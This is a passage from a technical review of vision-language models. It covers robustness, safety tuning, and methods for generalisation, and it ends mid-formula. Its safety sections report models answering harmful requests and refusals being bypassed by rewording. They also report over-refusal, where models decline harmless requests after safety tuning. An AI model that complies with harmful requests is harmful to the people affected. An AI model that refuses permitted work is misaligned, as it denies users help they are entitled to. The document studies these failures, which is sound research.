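*A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) applied this method to 26 models on four multiple-choice benchmarks. It recorded the probabilities each model gave to the options, then replaced the image or the text with random noise of a similar scale and recorded them again. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar analysis on 20 models and six benchmarks, and also measured how much accuracy each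 model lost without the image.

| Benchmark | Content | Larger part, on average | Accuracy lost without the image (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | General perception and reasoning | Synergy | 0.9 to 13.1 |
| MMStar | Questions chosen to need the image | Synergy | 0.9 to 15.5 |
| POPE | Whether an object is present | Synergy | 1.3 to 13.4 |
| MMMU | College-level exam questions | Text | 0.2 to 2.3 |
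| PMC-VQA | Medical images | Text | 0.2 to 2.8 |
| Reefknot | Relations between objects | Text | 0.5 to 3.8 |

The low ends of the ranges come from Gemma3, a model family that relied mostly on text in nearly every test. PMC-VQA is the most worrying row for a hospital, because a steady score there after a change of scanner could again mean that the model barely uses the images.

The decomposition suggests that changing either input should hurt performance on tasks with high synergy, while on tasks that rely on text, a new kind of image should matter less than a new kind of question. The evidence supports the prediction about images. Xiu and colleagues found that models with more synergy lost more accuracy without the image, with rank correlations of 0.81 on MMBench and 0.74 on POPE, but only 0.46 on Reefknot and 0.40 on PMC-VQA. Some of this correlation results from the method, because the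 synergy estimate depends on how the model's answers change when noise replaces the image. Neither team reports a comparable test of accuracy with altered questions.

The losses Fang and colleagues measured may also be too small. Without the image, Qwen3-VL-8B lost 12.0 points on MMBench in their tests, a quarter of its loss in *VLM-RobustBench*. Their text-only scores on POPE, between 73% and 84%, are hard to explain because POPE is a balanced yes/no test about objects in a picture. Differences in prompts or data could account for some of this. Both studies found that images contribute less on exam questions than on MMBench, so the ranking of tasks is more reliable than the size of the losses.

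Redundancy (R) was close to zero on the benchmarks with four options. This is compatible with the idea that image and question make up for damage to each other, because R measures only information about the answer, whereas the clear photograph of an umbrella helps the model recover the misspelt question.

Xiu and colleagues also repeated LLaVA-1.5's training and tracked the decomposition throughout. Synergy stayed low while the model trained on captions and rose during instruction tuning. This suggests that the tuning examples teach the model how to combine an image with a question, which would explain why models struggle with unfamiliar pairings. However, the method treats a model as undecided when it gives the listed options little probability, so a model that has not yet learned to answer multiple-choice questions would appear to have no synergy. The text-only part rose at the same time,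 so some of the increase in synergy may reflect the model learning the multiple-choice format.

Fang and colleagues then used the decomposition to weight training examples. They tripled the weight of examples where the model should have combined image and text but did so only a little, and halved the weight of those it answered mainly from the text. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples, this raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 62.0% to 64.3% on MMStar and from 87.2% to 88.5% on POPE. The largest gain on POPE, 1.9 points, was on the adversarial questions, as one would expect if reliance on text contributes to hallucinating objects that usually appear with those in the image. Gemma3-12B, which relied mostly on text from the start, fell from 56.2% to 54.3% on MMStar.

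## Safety behaviour learned from a narrow set of examples

A model refuses, rather than abstains, when it could answer but the answer would help someone do harm. A vision-language model usually learns to refuse before it processes any images, when its language model is trained on text.

Safety training can fail to carry over to deployment in several ways. Visual instruction tuning can weaken the language model's original refusals. Extra tuning to restore them can make refusal depend on the wording of the training examples. A photograph can also make an otherwise harmless question dangerous. Adding more safety examples would fix some of these problems better than others, although all of them look like a shortage of such examples.

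### How visual tuning weakens refusals

LLaVA's conversation data contain many examples of answering a question and few of declining one. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect by asking LLaVA-1.5 and its original language model, Vicuna, the same text-only questions. One of the tests, XSTest, has 200 harmful questions and 250 harmless ones that sound harmful, such as how to "shoot a photo".

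The 7-billion-parameter Vicuna answered 9.5% of the harmful questions, and LLaVA answered 26.5%. LLaVA also answered more of the harmless ones, 91.2% compared with 74.0%. Tuning had made it more willing to answer both kinds of question, which was an improvement for the harmless ones. The scoring counts any reply without a standard refusal phrase as an answer, so some of the replies counted as answers to harmful questions may have been useless.

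The tuning data caused part of the problem. Llama-Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, flagged 247 of LLaVA's examples as unsafe. Retraining without them lowered the share of harmful questions that the 7-billion-parameter model answered from 26.5% to 22.5%. Zong and colleagues conclude that cleaning the data only partly restores safety. That holds for this model, but the 13-billion-parameter one recovered almost completely on this test. It answered 10.0% of the harmful questions before cleaning and 6.5% after, which is two questions more than the Vicuna model it was built on (5.5%).

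### What the image adds

None of those questions came with an image. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, cite studies in which visual tuning made the language model only slightly less safe, and they looked for the cause in the image. For each request with an image, they made a text version in which a caption replaced the image. They trained linear probes on the internal vectors of LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, another early model, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes reached about 90% accuracy on the text versions and about 65% on the image versions. Probes trained on the text versions classified about 70% of the harmful requests with images as safe.

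To measure this change, the team compared two directions inside the model:

s = average vector of harmless text requests − average vector of harmful text requests

m = average vector of image requests − average vector of their text versions

Adding an image shifts the model's activations by m. If m points the same way as s, the direction from harmful to harmless requests, the image makes a harmful request look more like a harmless one. The cosine similarity between m and s (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was above 0.7 for the harmful requests that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. Subtracting the part of m that lies along s reduced harmful answers in all five models tested.

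A model wrote each caption with access to the request, so a caption may name a danger that the picture only shows, and some of the gap between 90% and 65% may come from poor recognition of images. But blank images, which have no content to misread, also moved the vectors towards the harmless side. According to *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025), the separation between image and text vectors arises in pre-training and persists through fine-tuning, and models with a larger separation are less safe.

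Newer models refuse more consistently. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten models with harmful requests, harmless requests unrelated to the picture, and a neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown. The table gives refusal rates in percent for six of them. "Written" means the image contains the harmful request as text.

| Model | Harmful request, no image | Harmful request, harmful picture | Harmless request, no image | Harmless request, harmful picture | Neutral request, harmful picture | Neutral request, written |
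|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 76.9 | 3.5 | 18.6 | 62.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 6.1 | 41.6 | 56.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.1 | 2.4 | 17.5 | 93.4 | 100.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.5 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 1.8 | 17.4 | 89.1 | 99.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 67.8 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 61.7 |

A harmful picture weakened refusal in Qwen2.5-VL and GLM-4.1V, strengthened it in Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma-4, and made little difference in the other two models. It also caused over-refusal, with Qwen3-VL-2B declining 41.6% of harmless requests unrelated to the picture.

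The models refused more often when the harm was in words than when it was only in the picture. This could be because refusal still depends on the text training, or because a picture may leave the purpose of a request unclear when text would state it. Evidence from inside the models supports the first explanation. Li and colleagues found an average of 88 neurons per model, under 0.01% of the total, whose removal lowered refusal of harmful text by 9 to 33 percentage points. The same search with harmful images found at most nine neurons in any model, and removing them had no consistent effect. *V-DEAL* (2026) reports a similar imbalance for video, where harmful footage paired with a harmless question usually activates the internal direction linked to refusal less than harmful text does.

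### The case for safety tuning

The obvious remedy is to add refusals to the visual training data, and Zong and colleagues built VLGuard to do this. GPT-4V wrote the dataset's roughly 3,000 instructions and replies, which cover 2,000 images. Each of the 977 harmful images has one instruction, and the reply explains what is wrong with the image. Each of the 1,023 harmless images has a harmless instruction with an answer and a harmful instruction with a refusal. The table gives the percentage of requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered.

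| Test | Original model | Tuned on VLGuard alone | VLGuard plus 5,000 ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests about harmless images | 87.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Requests about harmful images | 72.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Harmful XSTest questions | 26.5 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| Harmless XSTest questions | 91.2 | 41.6 | 80.8 |

Tuning on VLGuard alone caused severe over-refusal, and adding the ordinary examples removed most of it. The resulting model answered more of the harmless XSTest questions than Vicuna did. Three human evaluators mostly preferred the tuned models' replies to harmful requests and had no consistent preference on harmless ones. A model tuned without any privacy examples still refused all the privacy-related harmful images in the test.

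This is evidence that a small amount of safety data can change a model's behaviour, including on a topic absent from that data. But VLGuard's test images come from the same collections as its training images, and GPT-4V wrote both sets of instructions, so the test is close to in-distribution for the tuned model. The privacy experiment changed the topic but not the writing style. VLGuard also covers only images or requests that are harmful in themselves. It leaves out the cases in MMSafeAware, a benchmark introduced in *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (2025), where the image and the text are each harmless alone but unsafe together.

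The ordinary examples may also need to suit the model. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes tuning LLaVA and InternVL2-8B on VLGuard together with 5,000 examples from LLaVA's own data. LLaVA stayed as helpful as before, while InternVL2-8B became overly defensive. The paper attributes LLaVA's result to the match between the added examples and its original training data, although the two models differ in other ways.

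### Refusals tied to wording

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, counted the opening words of the questions in VLGuard. One common word opens more than 80% of the questions that get an answer, and another opens only requests that get a refusal. Neither word is related to harm, but a model can lower its loss by using this spurious correlation to decide whether to refuse. Refusal then depends partly on phrasing, and models tuned on VLGuard often answered harmful requests that they had refused when worded differently.

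The same shortcut causes over-refusal. The table gives the percentage of harmless questions that each version of LLaVA-1.5-7B refused, and its accuracy on VQAv2, an ordinary test of answering questions about images. SPA-VL is a separate safety dataset. NPO and RMU are unlearning methods, which try to remove harmful knowledge without teaching the model a set reply.

| Version | VLGuard questions as written | VLGuard questions reworded to resemble refused ones | SPA-VL questions as written | VQAv2 accuracy |
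|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.7 | 78.5 |
| Tuned with VLGuard's refusals | 4.5 | 91.8 | 68.7 | 78.2 |
| Unlearning, NPO | 2.5 | 11.7 | 16.6 | 77.3 |
| Unlearning, RMU | 1.3 | 7.6 | 18.1 | 77.0 |

The refusal rate of 68.7% on SPA-VL matters most for ordinary use, because nobody had reworded those questions. An evaluator who used only VLGuard would have put over-refusal at 4.5%. The original LLaVA refuses almost nothing on VLGuard but refused 14.7% of the SPA-VL questions, so some of them probably touch on sensitive subjects. That does not explain the rise to 68.7% after safety tuning. When Chen and colleagues masked the opening word of harmless questions that the tuned model tended to refuse, the probability of refusal fell.

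Current text models show a milder version of this gap. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 0.4–2.8% of the XSTest questions but 15.2–45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless requests. FalseReject is adversarial by design, so its questions do not represent ordinary use. Still, a low refusal rate on XSTest is weak evidence about over-refusal elsewhere.

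### What unlearning puts in place of a refusal

Ordinary safety tuning gives the model a harmful request and trains it to produce a refusal, which it can link to any feature of the request. Unlearning has no refusal to imitate. RMU pushes the model's internal vectors for harmful examples towards a random vector v:

unlearning loss = average of ‖internal vector of a harmful example − c · v‖²

Here c sets the length of the target. NPO instead makes the harmful examples less probable than they were under the original model. Both add a second loss on ordinary examples so that the model keeps its other abilities.

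Unlearning greatly reduced over-refusal and sensitivity to wording, but lowered scores on most ordinary tests by one or two points. The model tuned with RMU also rarely refused VLGuard's harmful requests. Only 4.8% of its replies were refusals, 1.3% were harmful, and 94.0% were irrelevant, giving the user neither help nor an explanation. With NPO, about half the replies were irrelevant and half were refusals.

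The low over-refusal rates count only refusals, so they would not include irrelevant replies to harmless questions. The VQAv2 scores suggest that such replies are rare on everyday questions. They could still occur on harmless questions about sensitive subjects, whose internal vectors are probably closer to those of harmful requests.

A better evaluation would check separately whether a reply shows awareness of the hazard and whether it withholds the requested help, as *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) does. A reply that does both is a genuine refusal. A refusal that shows no awareness is a blind refusal, and a reply that avoids the request without showing awareness is a deflection. A single safety score can count all three as successes.

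### When the scene makes the question dangerous

*Multimodal Situational Safety* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces MSSBench, a benchmark for situational safety, meaning that whether a request is safe can depend on the image that comes with it. For example, "How can I practise running here?" is an ordinary question on a clear path but a dangerous one at the edge of a cliff. The benchmark has 1,960 pairs, each combining an image with a question or instruction, and half of the pairs are safe. For the 1,200 chat pairs, GPT-4o was given a COCO photograph, proposed an activity that would be safe there, and described a setting in which it would be unsafe. The team then found a web image of the unsafe setting, and three researchers checked the results. The other 760 pairs are household instructions for a robot, such as switching on a microwave, which is unsafe if there is a knife inside.

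Models tested in 2024 answered most requests, even in unsafe scenes. GPT-4o responded appropriately to 98.8% of the safe chat scenes but only 19.8% of the unsafe ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on the unsafe chat scenes, at 43.5%, but scored only 13.4% on the unsafe robot tasks. Asking models to reason explicitly about safety raised their average scores but also made them oversensitive in safe scenes.

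In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) tested seven recent commercial models on the chat scenes. The models had to classify each scene as safe or unsafe, which is easier than volunteering a warning, so the scores are not comparable with those from 2024. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Safe scenes | Unsafe scenes | All scenes | Scenes with matched image files |
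|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.3 | 82.5 | 88.4 | 92.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 84.3 | 79.3 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.5 | 75.8 | 79.2 | 79.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5 | 61.2 | 78.8 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 92.5 | 64.2 | 78.3 | 84.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 84.8 | 63.5 | 74.2 | 71.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 81.8 | 49.7 | 65.8 | 66.5 |
| Image-size rule | 93.0 | 71.7 | 82.3 | 50.0 |

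The last row shows a flaw in the benchmark. The safe images come from COCO and the unsafe ones from the web, and the web images tend to be larger. A rule that labels an image unsafe if its longest side exceeds 640 pixels scores 82.3% without using the scene. The last column covers 88 pairs in which the two images have the same size and similar file properties. On these pairs, the models score close to or above their overall scores, so they probably did not rely on image size. But with so few pairs, differences of up to 4.5 points between models could be due to chance.

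HoliSafe has a different gap. The safe and unsafe versions of a case share one image, so only the request distinguishes them. Seven of the fourteen small open models that Barrios and Barrios also tested ranked those cases better without the image than with it. A high score on HoliSafe is therefore poor evidence that a model takes the scene into account.

A conversation can also change what a question means. *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains 12,032 three-turn dialogues about scenes from MSSBench. Asking which part of a cliff might give way is sensible for a hiker who wants to stay safe, but not for someone who has just asked about hurting another person there. The safe and unsafe dialogues share most of their turns, so a model has to consider the whole conversation. The fifteen models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, tended either to miss risks that built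 up gradually or to refuse harmless requests.

### Recognising a danger without mentioning it

Barrios and Barrios also examined whether models miss the danger or fail to act on it. For each scene, they compared the probabilities that the small open models gave to "safe" and "unsafe". Qwen3.5-2B scored the dangerous scene as riskier in 88.0% of the 600 MSSBench chat pairs, but only 69.8% of its safe/unsafe labels were right. They split this difference into three parts:

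R − A = (A* − A) + (AUROC − A*) + (R − AUROC)

R is the share of pairs ranked correctly, A is the accuracy of the labels, and A* is the best accuracy any single threshold could reach. Unlike R, AUROC also compares scenes from different questions. For Qwen3.5-2B, A* is 79.0% and AUROC is 85.9%, so the three parts are 9.2, 6.9 and 2.1 points.

The first part comes from a threshold that is too high, so the model needs too much evidence before it labels a scene unsafe. The second comes from overlap between the scores of safe and unsafe scenes, which no threshold can remove. The third arises because the model's ranking works only when both scenes come with the same question. Some difference between R and A is unavoidable, since picking the riskier of two scenes is easier than judging one alone.

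The models did much worse when nobody asked them about safety. Qwen3.5-2B mentioned a risk in 55.3% of its answers about unsafe scenes and 45.3% of those about safe ones. For LFM2.5-VL-3B, the figures were 24.7% and 26.0%, so its warnings did not help distinguish unsafe scenes from safe ones. In one case, a user standing on a railway track asked for the best camera settings for photographing moving trains. LFM2.5-VL-3B gave "unsafe" a probability of 70.4% when asked for a label, but its ordinary answer explained shutter speeds and did not mention the track.

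### Would broader safety data help?

Adding safety data seems to restore most of the refusals lost through visual tuning. Mixing VLGuard into LLaVA's normal tuning set lowered the share of harmful XSTest questions it answered from 26.5% to 4.0%, less than half of Vicuna's rate. However, the added examples need images. When Zong and colleagues used text-only safety data instead, the model refused harmful text-only requests but still answered 85.1% of the harmful requests about VLGuard's harmless images. The examples may also need to cover more kinds of task. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning changed how two models internally represented harmful requests to locate something in an image. The vectors for these requests moved closer to those of refused requests, while the vectors for harmless controls did not move.

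Reducing refusals that depend on a request's wording requires more varied data, not just more data. SPA-VL is large, but most of its questions open with the same common word, so adding more of them would repeat the bias. The wording of a request should not predict whether the reply is a refusal. To test whether opening words cause over-refusal, researchers could rewrite VLGuard so that its harmful and harmless requests begin in the same ways, then measure over-refusal on SPA-VL again. If it remained high, the opening words could not be the main cause.

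Situational safety is a different problem because it depends on the scene as well as the question. MSSBench pairs each chat question with a safe scene and an unsafe one, so any rule based on the question alone is right exactly half the time. In a scene with a cliff edge, for example, the model has to recognise the edge and work out what could happen to someone running there. Training examples could still teach the model to mention dangers it already detects, which would address the part of the gap that comes from the threshold. For the two open models that ranked the chat scenes best, a better threshold would close about a third to a half of the difference between ranking and labelling. Closing most of the rest would require the model to distinguish safe from unsafe scenes more reliably.

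In the robot tasks, the models' scores depend mostly on the instruction and hardly on the scene. Barrios and Barrios isolated 150 pairs that differed only in the simulated scene. On these pairs, all fourteen open models performed close to chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.60.

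## Ways to reduce the failures

A better threshold can produce a warning when the model already has the information to give one, but it would hardly have helped in the robot tasks, where the scores barely depended on the scene. Every remedy is similarly limited by what it changes. Developers can broaden the training data, change the training objective, put worked examples in the prompt, or have the model decline when it is likely to be wrong. Some of these methods greatly improve performance on particular tests, but they often reduce it elsewhere.

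### More varied training data

Adding the missing examples to the training data fixed several of the failures described earlier, such as LLaVA's difficulty naming objects and MedScope's tendency to miss collapsed lungs. Both additions brought the test material into the training distribution, so the results don't show whether more varied training data also helps with material that remains outside it.

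Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner comparison in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, although most of their models are small networks that classify video, sound and sensor recordings. One of their datasets, EPIC-Kitchens, shows people's actions in three kitchens. After ordinary training on one kitchen, the networks recognised 51.3% of the actions in another. After training on two, they recognised 59.8% in the third. The extra kitchen therefore improved performance outside the training data, but it also added recordings, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from variety and how much from quantity.

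Varied training data helped even more with recordings of a faulty motor. Networks trained on three operating conditions diagnosed 71% to 84% of faults in the fourth, depending on the training method. Those trained on only the first diagnosed 2% to 18%.

The same benchmark includes CLIP and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, neither of which had any training on these tasks. On HAC, where people, animals and cartoon characters perform the same seven actions, the largest CLIP scored 91.1%, close to the 92.8% of a network trained on the test material itself and far above the 71.0% of the best network trained on the other two kinds of performer. On the kitchen videos, which are filmed from the cook's viewpoint, CLIP scored only 33.0% and the better of two Qwen models 39.7%. Dong and colleagues credit the HAC result to web-scale pre-training, which covers animals and cartoons well. Broad data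 seems to help here mostly by covering more kinds of input, and it apparently did not cover kitchen video from the cook's viewpoint well enough.

### A bottleneck inside the model

Vittle, the training method that Oh and colleagues derived from the information bottleneck, leaves the data alone and changes the objective. In its ideal form, training would

maximise I(Z; Y) − β · I(Z; X)

where X is the query, Y the reference answer, Z the vectors inside the model, and β the weight of the second term. The first term favours vectors that predict the answer. The second penalises everything the vectors record about the query, so a detail is worth keeping only if it helps enough with the answer. Frost on a photograph of a bus says nothing about the colour of the bus, and a model trained this way should record less of it.

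Neither term can be computed for real images and text, so the method uses computable bounds instead. In a language model with 32 layers, it works as follows.

1. The first 24 layers process the query as usual and produce a vector z for each token.
2. Two small added networks, one for image tokens and one for text tokens, turn each z into a mean μ and a variance σ² for every component.
3. The model draws a random vector z̃ = μ + σ · ε, where ε is standard normal noise.
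4. The last eight layers receive the mixture (1 − α)z + αz̃. During training α rises to 0.5, and in use the model takes the plain average of the two vectors.

The loss is then

loss = −log p(answer | mixed vectors) + β [D_KL(image vectors ‖ prior) + D_KL(text vectors ‖ prior)]

The prior is a reference distribution. One version of Vittle fixes it at mean 0 and variance 1, and the other learns it during training. With the fixed prior, each component adds ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) to the divergence. A component with mean 2 and variance 0.1, which carries a clear signal, adds 2.70, while one with mean 0.2 and variance 0.9, which is mostly noise, adds 0.02. The divergence is multiplied by a weight β, equal to 0.1 divided by the number of components, to keep it from outweighing the ordinary loss when vectors are long.

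Vittle's bottleneck is looser than the one in the underlying theory, because the original vector z still reaches the last layers at half weight and the penalty applies only to z̃. The tuning data also determines what counts as relevant. If umbrellas predict "rainy" in 90% of the examples, the bottleneck gives the model no reason to drop that shortcut. Vittle should therefore help more with blur and typing errors than with spurious correlations.

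The results on altered LLaVA-Bench COCO questions fit the first half of that expectation. The table gives relative scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with the change from ordinary tuning in brackets. Weight decay is a standard technique that keeps a network's weights small.

| Training | Clean | Image altered | Text altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vittle, fixed prior | 76.1 (−1.7) | 74.2 (+0.8) | 74.1 (+1.9) | 64.4 (+2.1) |
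| Vittle, learned prior | 76.7 (−1.1) | 73.9 (+0.5) | 73.0 (+0.8) | 62.7 (+0.4) |
| Weight decay | 74.1 (−3.7) | 72.1 (−1.3) | 73.0 (+0.8) | 59.5 (−2.8) |

With the fixed prior, the loss from altering both inputs shrank by 3.8 points, from 15.5 to 11.7. But only 2.1 of those points came from a higher score on altered questions, since the score on clean questions also fell by 1.7.

The ranking of the two versions reversed on questions from real users. The learned prior raised the score on WildVision-Bench from 60.0 to 60.4, while the fixed prior lowered it to 59.7. Gains were larger on LLaVA-Bench-Wilder, where the learned prior raised the relative score from 156.9 to 168.8. Oh and colleagues suggest that the learned prior lets the model adapt more freely to unusual queries, while the fixed one is better at suppressing small disturbances. If so, a developer would need to know which kind of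 shift to expect before choosing between them. Average accuracy on four general benchmarks stayed within 0.2 points of ordinary tuning.

The theoretical explanation for Vittle's gains is less convincing than the scores. The team argued that Vittle brings the internal vectors of clean and altered questions closer together, and that this lowers EMID, the estimated loss of effective mutual information. The divergence between the vectors did fall, from 0.068 to 0.047 with the fixed prior and 0.048 with the learned one. Some of that follows from the design, since the penalty pulls all vectors towards the same prior. But EMID fell only from 0.026 to 0.025 with the fixed prior, which did best on altered questions. The learned prior lowered it to 0.021 and did worse. If lower EMID explained the gains, the learned prior should have done better than the fixed one.

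The cost is modest. Vittle adds 1.5% more trainable parameters, about 21% to the total training time and 2% to the time per answer.

### Dedicated methods against plain training

A well-tuned ordinary model might match a method that reports gains of only one or two points. Dong and colleagues tested this on eight methods designed to help multimodal networks generalise to new domains. They gave every method the same data splits and the same search over settings, chose the settings without using the test domain, and trained 7,402 networks. The table gives accuracy in percent. The networks used video and sound for both kinds of action.

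| Task | Plain training | Best dedicated method | Trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in kitchens | 59.8 | 64.9 | 71.1 |
| Actions by people, animals and cartoons | 68.9 | 71.0 | 92.8 |
| Motor faults | 69.9 | 78.2 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment of speakers | 65.6 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

Dong and colleagues call the improvements marginal, which is fair for sentiment but understates the eight-point gain on motor faults. They also stress that no method was best everywhere. MBCD led in the kitchens but did worse than plain training on motor faults and sentiment. However, MOOSA, which adds puzzles such as reconstructing one signal from another, beat plain training in all four rows, by between 1.0 and 8.3 points. So dedicated methods can help, but adding a second kitchen to the training data helped more (8.5 points) than the best method for the kitchens (5.1 points). None of the eight is a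 method for tuning vision-language models, so the result is only a reason for caution about Vittle, which has not been through a comparison of this kind here.

### Worked examples in the prompt

A user who can't retrain a model, such as a closed one, can still show it a few labelled images before asking about a new one. This should help most when the encoder captures the relevant details but the model hasn't learned which words describe them.

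Zhou and colleagues, who had picked out four medical datasets by their near-chance accuracy, compared three ways of choosing a single example for Gemini. They chose it at random, or took the labelled image whose CLIP vector was most similar to that of the new image, or did the same with an encoder they had trained further. The extra training used labelled images from other hospitals or sources. It pulled images of the same disease together wherever they came from and pushed different diseases apart, by minimising

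−log [exp(z · z⁺) / Σ exp(z · z⁻)]

where z is an image's vector, z⁺ the vector of an image with the same label, and the sum runs over vectors z⁻ of the images it is contrasted with. A second loss trained the encoder to predict the label directly.

| Example in the prompt | Camelyon17 (%) | COVID (%) | HAM10000 (%) | NIH-Chest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2 | 52.8 | 32.6 | 13.3 |
| Random | 53.9 | 44.5 | 25.7 | 9.0 |
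| Nearest, ordinary CLIP | 59.9 | 51.7 | 28.7 | 10.4 |
| Nearest, encoder trained further | 62.8 | 54.2 | 40.9 | 13.4 |

A random example lowered accuracy on all four datasets. (The paper's text gives smaller drops for HAM10000 and NIH-Chest than its table does.) Even the best method changed average accuracy little on COVID and NIH-Chest. On COVID, two large effects nearly cancelled: accuracy rose from 44.2% to 67.1% on images from one source and fell from 62.2% to 39.9% on images from the other. A hospital could not tell from the average whether the method would raise or lower accuracy on its own images.

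More examples helped when the trained encoder chose them. With seven examples, accuracy on Camelyon17 was 34.2 points higher than with none. But the encoder gained 32.4 points there when used alone as a classifier after similar training, and the prompts beat it by only one to six points across the four datasets. Zhou and colleagues also reported the best result from one to seven examples, which favours the prompts. Most of the improvement on tissue slides therefore came from the labelled training images. Gemini may have copied the most common label among the examples, as a nearest-neighbour classifier does. A vote among the examples' labels, without Gemini, would test this.

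To estimate how well the model could do with the best example for each slide, the team tried 50 different examples with each of 77 tissue slides. For 73 slides, at least one example led to the right answer, compared with 44 right answers without examples. This upper limit is weak because the question has only two options, so a model that answered at random would almost certainly be right at least once in 50 attempts.

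Choosing examples with the trained encoder increased the time per question from 5.2 to 11.8 seconds. A bigger drawback is that the method needs a set of labelled medical images, both to train the encoder and for the prompts.

### When the examples differ from the test

In their study of fourteen models, Zhang and colleagues got much better results with random examples, but they made the task easier by reducing each dataset to two balanced groups of categories and drawing examples equally from both. On a set of COVID X-rays, GPT-4V rose from 44.9% without examples to 92.9% with four. On camera-trap animals it rose from 63.4% to 100% with eight, and on skin lesions from 53.9% to 74.2%. Molecules were the exception, probably because a handful of labelled drawings can't teach a model which ones are active. With eight examples, GPT-4V fell from 44.7% to 27.2% on one molecular set, and Gemini fell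 from 50.3% to 45.3%.

Most of the gain remained when Zhang and colleagues took the examples from another domain of the same dataset, such as sketches instead of photographs. Eight examples from another domain improved GPT-4V's accuracy on camera-trap animals by 28.8 points, compared with 36.6 points for examples from the test domain.

The proportions of the labels mattered more. With eight examples and a balanced test, the team varied the split between the two categories from 4:4 to as uneven as 1:7. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 24 uneven combinations of model, dataset and split, by up to 13.1 points. The models appear to treat the labels in the prompt as a hint about how common each answer is. This may also explain why a single random example did harm in the study by Zhou and colleagues, since one example shows only one label.

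In the harshest test, the examples in the prompt gave a misleading clue: each of the two categories appeared in only one domain, and the test images reversed the pairing. A hypothetical prompt might contain only sketches of dogs and photographs of cats, followed by a sketch of a cat. GPT-4V's accuracy on coloured handwritten digits dropped from 89.6% without examples to 49.0% with two, then recovered to 80.3% with eight. Gemini's accuracy on camera-trap animals fell from 92.9% without examples to 78.6% with two, then rose to 93.6% with eight.

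Zhang and colleagues conclude that such correlations pose a substantial threat, but their results are more mixed than that conclusion suggests. In seven of the ten combinations of model and dataset, models did better with eight misleading examples than with none. This is odd because the larger sets contained the same false clue and nothing to contradict it. Extra examples may simply make the task clearer. The experiment also didn't test the same images with the same number of examples but no false clue, so it can't measure how much damage the clue does.

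### Rewarding answers instead of imitating them

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. More than one answer can score well, so the model might depend less on the details of any particular set of examples.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains by imitation, with reinforcement learning (RL) on two tasks, using Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. The model had to combine the numbers on four pictured cards to make 24 in one task, and follow directions through street photographs in the other. Both methods started from the same briefly tuned model and used the same amount of computation. The table gives success rates in percent on the changed task, except for the last row, which gives the accuracy of single steps.

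| Training task | Changed task | Starting model | More imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black cards | Red cards | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Routes in New York | Routes in other cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |
| Face cards count as 10 | They count as 11, 12 and 13 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Compass directions | "Left" and "right" | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Imitation made the model worse in every row, most strikingly in navigation, where a model that had learned to choose only compass directions was nearly useless when the prompt required left and right.

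The card results are harder to interpret because the model trained by imitation also did worse than the one trained by reinforcement learning on black cards, the ones used in training. Ten further attempts with other settings did not fix this. Since the imitation model had not learned the game properly, its low score on red cards is weak evidence of poor generalisation. Its ability to read the cards also declined during training, while reinforcement learning improved this ability. Chu and colleagues suspect that imitation training concentrated on the many arithmetic tokens in each example answer and neglected the few that name the cards.

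Feedback may account for part of reinforcement learning's advantage. During training, a checking program commented on each attempt and the model could revise its answer. In a text-only version of the card game, the gain on the changed rule was 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking and 0.5 with one. This model also needed imitation training first. Without it, the answers in the text version were too disorganised to score, and reinforcement learning made no progress. Reinforcement learning also failed when it started from a model with too much imitation training.

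### Which examples do the damage

A reply from Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, puts the difference down to the data each method effectively uses. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model answers each question several times, here eight, and every answer k receives an advantage

A_k = (reward of k − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

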